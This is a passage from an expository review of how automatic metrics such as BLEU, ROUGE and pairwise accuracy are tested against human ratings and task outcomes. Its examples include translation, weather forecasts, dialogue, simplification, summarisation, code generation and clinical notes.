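YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference translation. For English to German, its apparently excellent agreement with human ratings came entirely from two of the 22 systems. For English to Russian, it gave a bad system a very high score, which made its correlation with human ratings strongly negative.

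In the Gujarati row, removing the outlier hid an error in BLEU, which had scored that system too high. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the figure without outliers. For the same reason, they ignored the metric's scores when choosing which systems to remove. A rule that dropped the points farthest from the line would have removed the NIST entry, the most informative of the seven.

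In 2019, WMT's organisers raised a concern that metrics might fail on good translations. For seven of 18 language pairs, correlations with human ratings fell towards zero or below it when the organisers kept only the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every four consecutive systems in the ranking and found that it varied widely throughout. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Four systems of nearly equal quality are too few to give a stable correlation.

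Similar results exist for summaries. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that summary metrics disagree with one another whenever the summaries are close in quality, whether they are good or bad.

### Pairwise accuracy

Most people use a metric to choose between two systems, so Mathur and colleagues also tested metrics on this task, using 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 data. When the BLEU difference was not statistically significant, raters still found one system better in about half of the pairs. When BLEU showed a statistically significant lead of up to 3 points, raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Published gains were often 1 or 2 points, which falls within that range.

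Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, made the choice between two systems the basis of the test. Their measure, pairwise accuracy (PA), is

PA = (pairs for which the metric and the raters favour the same system) ÷ (all pairs).

In the invented example, PA is 8/10. PA is Kendall's τ on another scale, since τ = 2 × PA − 1. Adding the bad system F raises PA only from 0.80 to 0.87, because F adds five easy pairs and PA ignores how far F scores below the other systems. Researchers can also pool pairs from many languages, which they cannot safely do with score differences, because a one-point gain on some metrics means different things in different languages.

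Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which a metric and human raters prefer the same system. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues measured it using 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 machine translation systems. The best metric agreed with the raters on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs. Many of the disagreements were over systems of nearly equal quality, where the raters' own preference could be chance. Agreement was 96.5% on the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings differed significantly, and 99.2% on the 1,176 clearest pairs. Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on how many near-ties a test contains, so a figure means little without that information. The machine translation conference WMT adopted the measure in 2021.

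### Soft pairwise accuracy

PA treats a hair's-breadth lead and a huge one alike, the same fault that had led WMT to drop Spearman's measure. Thompson and colleagues corrected this with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes into account how strong the evidence for each preference is:

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |pₕ − pₘ|).

Here pₕ is a p-value for the claim that system i is better than system j according to the raters, and pₘ is the same for the metric. To calculate it, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each segment or leaves them alone, then recomputes the difference between the averages. It does this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the fraction of runs in which the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. A value of 0.01 is strong evidence for i, 0.99 is strong evidence for j, and 0.5 means the two look the same.

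| Raters | Metric | pₕ | pₘ | PA credit | SPA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favour i | Slightly favours i | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Clearly favour i | Slightly favours j | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Slightly favour i | Clearly favours i | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Clearly favour i | Clearly favours j | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first two rows, the metric shows almost no difference between the systems. PA gives one row full credit and the other none, while SPA gives both similar partial credit.

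WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024 for three practical reasons. When Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems, the ranking of metrics changed less under SPA than under PA. SPA scores also settled with fewer rated segments. Third, SPA separated metrics that PA could not. The 2022 English-to-German data has 14 systems and so only 91 pairs, and PA gave 21 metrics just 11 different scores, including a five-way tie, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Across six data sets, SPA produced 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than PA.

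These are reasons to think SPA is steadier, but not that it is more correct, since nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics. SPA also penalizes a metric for detecting a real difference between two systems if raters have rated too few texts to separate them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) instead compares metrics by how much human rating they save.

### Whether adequacy or fluency decides

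All these measures need a single human score for each system. At WMT this is usually the MQM total, which is nearly the sum of the penalties for adequacy errors and for fluency errors. The penalty that varies more between systems has more influence on their ranking. If every system wrote equally fluent text, the ranking would depend on adequacy alone, and a metric that ignored fluency could still rank first among the metrics.

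In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found a strong bias towards adequacy in five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024. Adequacy penalties had an average variance of 0.36 between systems, compared with 0.12 for fluency penalties. Total penalties put 96% of system pairs in the same order as adequacy did, but only 76% in the same order as fluency. In 26% to 33% of pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric can match the ranking on only one of the two qualities.

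Part of the tilt toward adequacy over fluency comes from raters, who may regard errors of meaning as more serious. Shayegh and colleagues treated that part as expert opinion and did not correct it. The rest comes from which systems were included in the evaluation. To reduce it, they built artificial systems from the real outputs. The first consisted of the most adequate translation of every segment, the second of the next most adequate, and so on, and they did the same for fluency. Adding balance in this way changed the ranking of metrics by pairwise accuracy, with one learned metric falling from first to seventh of 13 and another rising from seventh to third.

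Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, reject artificial systems as unrealistic. They also abandon the aim of removing the bias. An uneven set of systems is a fault only if it differs from the systems that exist in the world, and nobody knows how those are distributed. They propose instead that researchers choose the balance openly. Their balance parameter is

β = σ²ₐ ÷ (σ²ₐ + σ²_f),

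where σ²ₐ is the variance of the systems' adequacy penalties and σ²_f that of their fluency penalties. It runs from 0, when the systems differ only in fluency, to 1, when they differ only in adequacy. The variances in the 2025 paper give about 0.9 for Chinese to English in 2023 and about 0.7 for English to German in 2024, so the two tests were not measuring quite the same thing.

Shayegh and Kazemi change β by giving each real system a weight. The weights add up to 1, and each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its two weights.

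| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Equal weights | Weights for β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, the variances of adequacy and fluency are 0.89 and 0.22, so β is 0.8. A metric that detects only adequacy errors orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties A with C. A metric that detects only fluency errors orders only A and C correctly. Lowering β to 0.5 requires giving B much less weight, because all the variation in adequacy comes from B. The pair A and C then has over three-quarters of the weight, and the fluency metric does better.

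Many sets of weights would give the same β. Shayegh and Kazemi choose the set closest to equal weights, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, and provide an exact algorithm for finding it. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of systems. Here it is about 2.3 out of 3, so the result now rests mainly on two systems.

To check the method, they mixed known amounts of adequacy or fluency signal into real metrics, so they knew how the resulting metrics leaned relative to one another. As β rose, the reweighted test increasingly favoured the adequacy-leaning versions in all 11 data sets. They then applied the test to variants of two popular learned metrics, MetricX and xCOMET. The order of the variants changed repeatedly with β on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but hardly changed on the 2024 English-to-German data. A ranking of metrics can therefore depend on the mix of systems,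 but it does not always.

Reweighting cannot create variety that a data set lacks. In the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese data, nearly all pairs of systems had a similar balance of adequacy and fluency, so β could change only slightly before most pairs were discarded. The same value of β also favours adequacy or fluency to different degrees in different data sets. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the test agrees. They also found that removing systems at random still changes the ranking of metrics when β stays fixed, so adequacy and fluency explain only part of the instability.

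Researchers disagree about how a test of metrics should balance meaning against readability. DiIanni and Deutsch believe a good test should favour metrics that catch errors of meaning, since a clumsy sentence often still conveys the message. That seems right for a medicine leaflet but less obviously right for a novel. Shayegh and colleagues took no position in 2025 and said the balance should depend on the task.

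### Is a single quality score the right target?

Dozens of papers have complained that metrics correlate poorly with human judgements of quality. Gehrmann and colleagues question whether such a correlation would be desirable at all, because quality is "a vastly under-defined property". If raters mean different things by quality, a metric that matches their average rating doesn't measure any one property.

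Gehrmann and colleagues want metrics with narrower, better-defined jobs, each checked against human ratings of the same narrow quality. They have good evidence that the word "quality" is vague. One review they cite covered 165 papers with human evaluations and found 204 names for qualities of text, which it reduced to 71 distinct criteria. Papers that reported on "fluency" were measuring 15 different criteria. Another study, using ratings from a 2004 summarisation contest, found almost no correlation between how well a summary was written and how much of the content it covered, so an average of the two would be a poor measure of either. A third study altered texts in controlled ways, such as jumbling words or changing numbers, and concluded that tuning a metric towards overall quality produces one that measures no single aspect correctly.

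Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues argued in 2021 that a single score is practical because someone has to decide whether to release the new system or keep the old one. With separate scores for fluency and adequacy, whoever reads them still has to weigh one against the other. This is a fair reason to end with one number, but it doesn't follow that the number should come from raters' unstated idea of quality.

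MQM answers part of the objection, at least for translation, because a reader can see which errors went into its total and recalculate it with other weights. Shayegh and colleagues used existing MQM annotations to compare each metric with the adequacy and fluency penalties separately, and found that most metrics lean towards adequacy. The β parameter keeps the single score but makes the weighting explicit.

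These replies work less well outside translation. Summaries and reports seldom have agreed error categories, and often the only human data is a score on a loosely worded scale. In those cases the objection still holds, and a correlation with "overall quality" is hard to interpret even when it is computed carefully.

Even for translation, the ratings do not measure usefulness, because MQM raters do not follow a text's instructions or use it to make a decision. WMT (2026) has moved its yearly test towards judging translations in context, which brings the ratings closer to real use. Perfect agreement between a metric and such raters would still not show whether readers can use the text.

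## How closely do word-overlap scores agree with readers?

BLEU agrees fairly well with human ratings when it ranks whole translation systems, but poorly in most other uses that researchers have tested. The broadest evidence is Reiter's 2018 review, which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers.

### A threshold borrowed from medicine

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, which is something quicker to measure than the outcome they care about. To test an AIDS drug, for example, they may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see who lives longer. A surrogate is useful only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome. Reiter treated BLEU as a surrogate for a text's value to its readers. The grades in the review follow the criteria of IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments,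 with one extra grade for negative correlations.

| Correlation with the real outcome | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | High |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Medium |
| 0 to 0.70 | Low |
| Below 0 | Negative |

IQWiG considers a surrogate measure only if its correlation is medium or high. Even a correlation of 0.70 is not a close match, because a straight line through the points accounts for only about half of the variation in the ratings (0.70² = 0.49).

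Reiter searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and kept results only from studies that used a standard version of BLEU, reported a correlation with human judgement and covered at least five systems or five texts. Fixed rules stop a reviewer from picking the papers that suit an argument, but a title search misses some relevant work.

The correlations with readers' judgements were mostly medium or high only when researchers compared whole machine translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts. They were also poor for programs that write text from data, whether researchers compared single texts or whole systems.

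Even for whole translation systems, the correlations varied widely. In WMT's yearly comparisons of English-to-German systems on news, BLEU's correlation with the human ranking rose from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then fell to 0.22 in 2014. WMT's switch from Spearman's measure to Pearson's may partly explain the 2014 drop, but the earlier figures all use Spearman's. From German to English, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. Across both directions and all ten years, only 6 of the 20 correlations reached 0.70, all of them in 2013 or later.

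Chance explains part of this variation. If the true correlation were 0.5 every year and ten systems took part, about 95% of the yearly results would fall between roughly −0.2 and 0.9. Reiter suspects the result also depends heavily on which systems take part, which texts they translate and how people rate the translations. A developer cannot tell in advance whether BLEU will agree with readers in a new evaluation.

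### Weather forecasts

Studies outside translation show more clearly where the scores go wrong. Reiter and Belz's *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009) compared programs that describe the wind for offshore oil rigs. Fourteen experienced forecast readers saw the raw weather data and gave the texts separate ratings from 1 to 7 for clarity and accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the same data.

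| Source of the forecast | Clarity | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime, a system of hand-written rules | 5.04 | 5.07 | 0.187 |
| Statistical program, most likely choices | 4.79 | 4.32 | 0.244 |
| SumTime's wording, a forecaster's content | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.281 |
| Statistical program, weighted random choices | 4.54 | 3.89 | 0.221 |
| Professional forecasters | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.227 |
| Simple template | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.106 |
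| Statistical program, unweighted random choices | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.162 |

BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with clarity but −0.28 with accuracy. The ROUGE scores were also negatively correlated with accuracy. SumTime and the template were the only programs that selected which wind changes to mention. Readers ranked them first and second for accuracy, but their BLEU scores placed them fifth and last. For one day, SumTime gave separate times for the wind's turn to west-south-west and then to south-south-west. One meteorologist had written only that the wind would back south-west later, and SumTime's fuller forecast shares fewer words with the reference.

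When Reiter and Belz left out those two programs, the remaining five sources all conveyed the same content, and BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86. They concluded that such metrics may be a fair guide to the quality of the language but not of the content. The evidence on language quality is weak because it comes from only five data points in a kind of writing with a tiny vocabulary, and none of the correlations would be significant under a stricter test.

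BLEU scores can depend heavily on where the references come from. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the meteorologists made the references by editing the professionals' forecasts. BLEU then gave the professionals' forecasts 0.95, and the next best score was 0.69, but nine expert readers ranked the same forecasts third of six.

### Restaurants and hotels

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested three programs that had learned to write from examples instead of following rules. The programs wrote short texts about restaurants and hotels, for example by turning a name, an area and a price range into a sentence. Crowd workers rated 2,460 outputs from 1 to 6 for informativeness (whether the text gave all the facts), naturalness and overall quality of language, with three ratings for each output.

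None of the 21 metrics reached a moderate correlation with human ratings of individual texts. The highest correlation for any word-overlap metric was 0.30, for informativeness, and none exceeded about 0.2 for naturalness or quality. Words per sentence alone had a correlation of 0.33 with informativeness in one set of texts.

One program wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". The raters gave it 6, the top score. The word-overlap metrics, rescaled to run from 1 to 6, gave it an average of 1.4. Another output just repeated "i but". The raters gave it 1 and the metrics gave it 1.1, only 0.3 lower than their score for the good sentence.

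The metrics agreed better with people about bad texts. Among outputs that raters found uninformative, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 for the rest. Novikova and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics to find system failures. But as the Donatello sentence shows, a low score does not prove that a text is bad, so someone still has to read it. Low ratings made up at most 7% of the total, so the metrics agreed least with people about the texts that the programs usually produced.

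Novikova and colleagues also report that word-overlap scores are reliable for comparing whole systems. In each of the three sets of texts, the system with more word overlap had the higher average rating for informativeness. But each set had only two systems, so there were only three comparisons, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Replies in a conversation

There are even more acceptable ways to reply in a conversation than to describe a hotel. If a friend suggests seeing a film, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active" and "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" are both sensible replies. If the first is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0.

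*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each had five possible replies, and 25 volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The study tested only adequacy and left out fluency because people had written four of the five replies.

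On the Twitter conversations, BLEU limited to unigrams and bigrams had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with readers' ratings, and ROUGE-L had 0.12. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. Noisy ratings cannot explain these weak correlations, because when Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95.

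Part of the small agreement on Twitter came from words that carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the agreement fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The usual BLEU, which counts matches of up to four words, scored all but four replies near zero. Its agreement with readers still reached 0.34 on Twitter, but only because smoothing lets shorter matches slightly affect the score.

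### Simpler sentences

Many programs that simplify text for struggling readers do so partly by splitting long sentences into several short ones. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, asked three native English speakers to rate simplified sentences for grammar, preservation of meaning and simplicity. They first compared BLEU with the ratings for seven sets of outputs without splits, then added versions in which people had split the sentences by hand.

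| BLEU's correlation with | No split sentences | Split sentences included |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Preservation of meaning | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Simplicity | −0.59 | −0.42 |

These figures are system-level, with eight references for each sentence. With one reference, BLEU's correlation with simplicity was −0.81 without splits and −0.60 with them. On the first set of outputs, BLEU correlated positively with grammar and negatively with simplicity, although both are parts of readability.

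This happens because BLEU gives high scores to sentences left unchanged. One of the seven "systems" copied its input and scored 94.6 out of 100, because the references stayed close to the original sentences. Sentences that people had split by hand averaged 73.0, though raters found them only slightly worse than the unchanged ones in grammar (4.43 against 4.80 out of 5) and meaning (4.70 against 5.00).

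Sulem and colleagues tried to make BLEU work better by using the hand-split sentences as references. Across six systems built mainly to split sentences, its correlation with simplicity ratings was still −0.70. On single sentences, BLEU correlated positively with all three ratings, but a simple measure of how little the system had changed its input correlated more strongly with each, and it needs no references. The comparisons covered few systems, with similar simplicity ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but BLEU's correlation with simplicity was negative in every system-level comparison.

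### News summaries

ROUGE was designed for summaries, so it should do best on them. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had 16 summarisation models each summarise 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. *WIDAR* (2022) describes coherence as the smooth flow from sentence to sentence, fluency as the grammar and readability of the sentences, consistency as factual agreement with the article, and relevance as how well the summary captures the important information. Coherence and fluency therefore concern readability, while consistency and relevance concern adequacy.

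The table gives Kendall's τ at the system level, with 11 references for each article.

| Metric | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.52 for fluency means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 76% of the pairs of systems as the experts did. For coherence, it matched the experts on about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. ROUGE-L, which Paulus and colleagues used as a training reward, agreed with the experts less than ROUGE-1 did on all four qualities.

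Most developers have one reference for each article, not 11, and the references can be poor. Those in this data set come from the news sites' own bullet points. One of them ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news, and the experts gave it 2.3 for relevance. The average length of the passages that a system copied from the article had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, a higher τ than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 had. Copying an article word for word is a safe way to avoid false statements, so ROUGE may agree with consistency ratings partly because it rewards copied text.

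The agreement is weak for single summaries. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021) reports that ROUGE-1's correlation with *SummEval*'s expert ratings of individual summaries was at most 0.28 for relevance and 0.07 for fluency. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), which covered 13 systems, also found only a weak relation between ROUGE and human ratings.

### Readability or adequacy?

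The studies disagree about whether word overlap better reflects how a text reads or what it says. Reiter and Belz found that it followed clarity but not accuracy. They contrast this with a 2005 study of computer-written paraphrases, in which Stent, Marge and Singhai found the reverse. In the hotel and restaurant texts, overlap followed informativeness slightly better than naturalness.

The most likely explanation is that overlap scores depend on whatever makes the texts differ most from their references. The five forecast sources with the same content differed only in wording, so only wording could affect their scores. In the paraphrase study, the single reference was the original sentence, so a program that changed little got a high score. Reiter and Belz suggest that raters would probably find such a paraphrase accurate, though not especially fluent. If this explanation is right, a good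 correlation with readability in one study is not a reason to expect the same in another.

### The case for BLEU

BLEU can still be useful to a developer who needs a quick, repeatable check on a change to a translation system. Reiter's review supports using it during development to weed out bad ideas, and the 2005 NIST results suggest that it works best for comparing systems built along similar lines.

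BLEU takes little effort only when the reference texts already exist. Reiter and Belz describe a project to summarise data about newborn babies in intensive care, in which a clinician can need several hours to write one reference text. Writing 100 would take two or three months of a clinician's time, which a hospital is unlikely to spare for a BLEU evaluation.

Reiter objects to using BLEU as the main evidence in a published paper. A misleading score can make a developer drop one good idea, but in a paper it can mislead everyone who builds on the work.

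### How researchers use the scores now

Most researchers still report these scores without checking them. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of the 102 that evaluated a system, 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human evaluation. BLEU and ROUGE were the two most common families of metrics. Researchers gave no reason for choosing a metric in 77% of cases, and they justified only five of the 634 uses by arguing that the metric agrees with human judgement.

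Fifty-three papers had both automatic scores and human ratings, but few compared the two, though this would have taken almost no extra work. Schmidtová and colleagues acknowledge that some papers may have used them to measure different qualities, but readers can't tell without stated reasons. About 64% of the papers that used BLEU didn't specify the implementation, which removes much of the advantage of a repeatable score.

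The older studies tested programs that are now obsolete, with forecasting systems from the 2000s and summarisers from 2019 at the latest, so their exact correlations no longer apply. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later evidence in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* and still found that correlations varied with the task, the data set, the quality of the systems and the expertise of the raters. Their review isn't fully independent confirmation, because it relies partly on the same studies by Reiter and Belz, Novikova and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues.

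The newer work they cite points the same way. Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, even though those summaries got lower scores on reference-based metrics. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues replaced the standard reference summaries with ones by freelance writers, and ROUGE-L then agreed better with ratings of faithfulness to the article. Bad references therefore explain some of the disagreement, and a better formula for counting words would not fix them.

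De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, translated 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto with three systems: a small model trained from scratch, a fine-tuned version of the general model Llama 3.1, and NLLB, a model built to translate among more than 200 languages. For each sentence, an annotator picked the best and worst translations. The table shows how often each metric scored the better of two translations higher. ChrF++ is a word-overlap metric that also counts matching runs of letters.

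| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| ChrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. With just under 300 comparisons in each direction, 52.2% could easily be luck, but 66.8% is unlikely to be. The learned metrics COMET and MetricX did better in both directions. Only one annotator judged each direction, and both annotators were also the paper's authors, so a different pair might have produced somewhat different figures.

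The metrics agreed more closely with the annotators on whole systems than on single sentences. ChrF++ ranked NLLB first of the three in both directions, the other metrics showed similar trends, and the annotators chose NLLB's translation as the best about half the time. A developer relying on the automatic scores would have picked the system the annotators preferred, even though BLEU scores gave almost no indication of which of two Esperanto sentences was better.

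## Do the scores predict whether a text is useful?

Most studies that check BLEU or ROUGE compare the scores with people's opinions of the texts. The people who rated the offshore wind forecasts judged how clear and accurate the texts seemed, but nobody measured whether one forecast helped them plan a day's work better than another.

An outcome-based evaluation measures what readers do with a text. Researchers can count the questions people answer correctly after reading it, look at the decisions they make, time an editor who corrects it, or record the mistakes people make when they follow it. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites an early example from 1999, when Young judged computer-written instructions by the number of mistakes people made with them. The survey calls such evaluations the most meaningful because they show how a system performs in use. Ratings and similarity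 scores are still more common, and increasingly so.

Readers' opinions are some evidence of usefulness, but a reader can find a summary pleasant without learning that it left out the one fact they needed. Reiter thinks the strongest test is to measure a system's effects in real use. None of the 34 papers in the BLEU review did this. Only one compared BLEU scores for whole systems with task outcomes, and it did so in a laboratory. Its correlations were all low or negative.

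### Finding the right picture

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) is about generating referring expressions, which are phrases such as "the large red chair" that pick out one thing among several. In a 2007 competition, programs received pictures of people or furniture, each with a list of attributes, and chose which attributes to mention so that a reader could find the target. Belz and Gatt took the output of 15 programs, turned the attributes into words with a simple converter, and asked people to click on the picture that the words described.

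They ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials (150 per system). In one, the description and the pictures appeared together, and the researchers measured the time until the participant clicked. In the other, participants read the description and then asked for the pictures, so the researchers could time reading and identification separately. The table gives results from this second experiment for four of the systems.

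| System | BLEU | Reading time | Identification time | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.521 | 1.84 s | 2.19 s | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0.457 | 1.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.0% |
| T-RS+ | 0.303 | 1.28 s | 1.81 s | 1.3% |
| IS-FBS | 0.166 | 1.46 s | 2.18 s | 7.3% |

IS-FBN had the highest BLEU score of the 15 systems, but its readers were the slowest. T-RS+ came 13th by BLEU, but its readers made the fewest mistakes.

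A metric that predicted usefulness would have strong negative correlations with reading time, identification time and wrong clicks, since lower values are better for all three. BLEU's correlations were 0.39, 0.04 and −0.08. ROUGE-2 did a little better, at 0.05, −0.33 and −0.36, but none of these six figures was statistically significant. The only significant correlation for a similarity metric was 0.54, between reading time and NIST, a version of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight. Systems with better NIST scores therefore tended to have slower readers. Yet the similarity metrics correlated strongly with one another. BLEU's correlation was 0.94 with NIST and 0.89 with a measure that compares the chosen attributes directly.

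Belz and Gatt concluded that a system's ability to write like a person "may be completely unrelated" to how well people perform with its output. The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. With 15 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The correlation of 0.39 for reading time depends on one system, IS-FBN. Recalculated from the published figures, it is −0.16 without IS-FBN and 0.19 without IS-FBS as well. BLEU probably did not favour slow descriptions in general, but these results give no evidence that it could identify the quick ones.

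The task was also narrow, because every description in the second experiment fitted only its target. Readers always had enough information to identify the target, so the systems differed only in finer points. The differences in error rate could be due to chance, since even the worst system led to only 11 wrong clicks in 150.

Human ratings do not reliably show whether a text is useful either. According to the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), similarity scores, people's judgements and task results often did not correlate in competitions on referring expressions. In a recent study, raters could not tell descriptions generated by modern neural networks from those generated by a simple rule-based program. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, suspected that the method was at fault. They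 kept the ratings but also gave participants two tasks, one on whether each description identified its target and one that asked for a better alternative. The ratings became more reliable and separated the systems better.

### Programs that have to pass tests

Computer code is a kind of text whose results are easy to measure, because a developer can run it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They argue that developers judge code this way too, since a team usually accepts new code only after it passes its tests.

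One of the problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Suppose the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The program `return [i - 1 for i in l]` fails because it subtracts 1, but it differs from the reference in only one of ten symbols, so its BLEU score is 0.66. The program `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` is correct, but it shares no run of three symbols with the reference, so its score without smoothing is 0.

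Chen and colleagues tested this on all the programs that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written for the 164 problems, scoring each against the reference solution. For each problem, the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They plotted the scores for four randomly chosen problems, and no cut-off would separate correct from incorrect programs in any of them. *VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap on two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

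Both studies use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If two of five programs work, pass@1 is 0.4. Three of the ten possible pairs contain no working program, so pass@2 is 0.7.

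Tests also pick out correct programs better than the model's own probabilities do. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 44.5% if the researchers kept the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% if they kept one that passed the tests.

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes seven or eight tests may still fail on other inputs. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could read and maintain the code. Despite these limits, they have become a standard for judging metrics. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) and *MATCH* (2025) both propose learned metrics for code and check them against test results for programs in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. *CodeBERTScore* also uses grades from experienced developers, who scored programs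 from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem).

### Summaries that programmers work from

Programmers often rely on a one-sentence summary of what code does. *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) tested such summaries on 45 students and professional developers. Participants read Java functions, each with a summary, and answered questions about what the code did. They also wrote their own code from a summary. For a given function, some participants had a human-written summary and others had a machine-generated one.

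People performed significantly better with the human summaries than with the machine ones (p = 0.029), but the study found no evidence that they thought the two kinds differed in quality. Their performance did not correlate with the summaries' BLEU or ROUGE scores. With only 45 participants, the study could have missed a small difference in opinion. The machine summaries came from systems much weaker than today's, so the gap between human and machine summaries may well have closed since. The finding about BLEU and ROUGE is less likely to be out of date, because neither formula has changed.

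### Correcting a doctor's note

When someone must check and correct a text before using it, editing time is a natural measure of its usefulness. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*. Five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and wrote their own notes, then corrected notes that programs had generated from the same consultations and listed all the errors they found. The researchers compared these results with scores from 18 automatic metrics.

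Counting the letters that must change to turn one text into another did as well as, and possibly better than, BERTScore, a much more complex metric based on a neural network. That is plausible, since correcting a note mostly means adding, deleting and replacing text. Oliva and colleagues point out that in this study too, the results varied with the choice of reference note.

Editing time can also be a poor measure of how serious an error is. If a generated note says "allergic to penicillin" when the patient said the opposite, a clinician can correct it in two seconds. A clumsy paragraph about the patient's sleep may take a minute to rewrite. The paragraph would count as the worse fault by editing time, although the allergy error is the one that could harm the patient if the clinician missed it. A hospital would therefore want to know the editing time and the number of errors, and have a list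 of the errors sorted by severity.

### Fluent but wrong, rough but sufficient

A reader who needs a translation usually cannot read the original, so bad grammar is the only fault they can easily see. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) surveyed people who saw flawed translations among good ones. Participants reacted strongly to translations that read badly, but were much less concerned about fluent translations with the wrong meaning.

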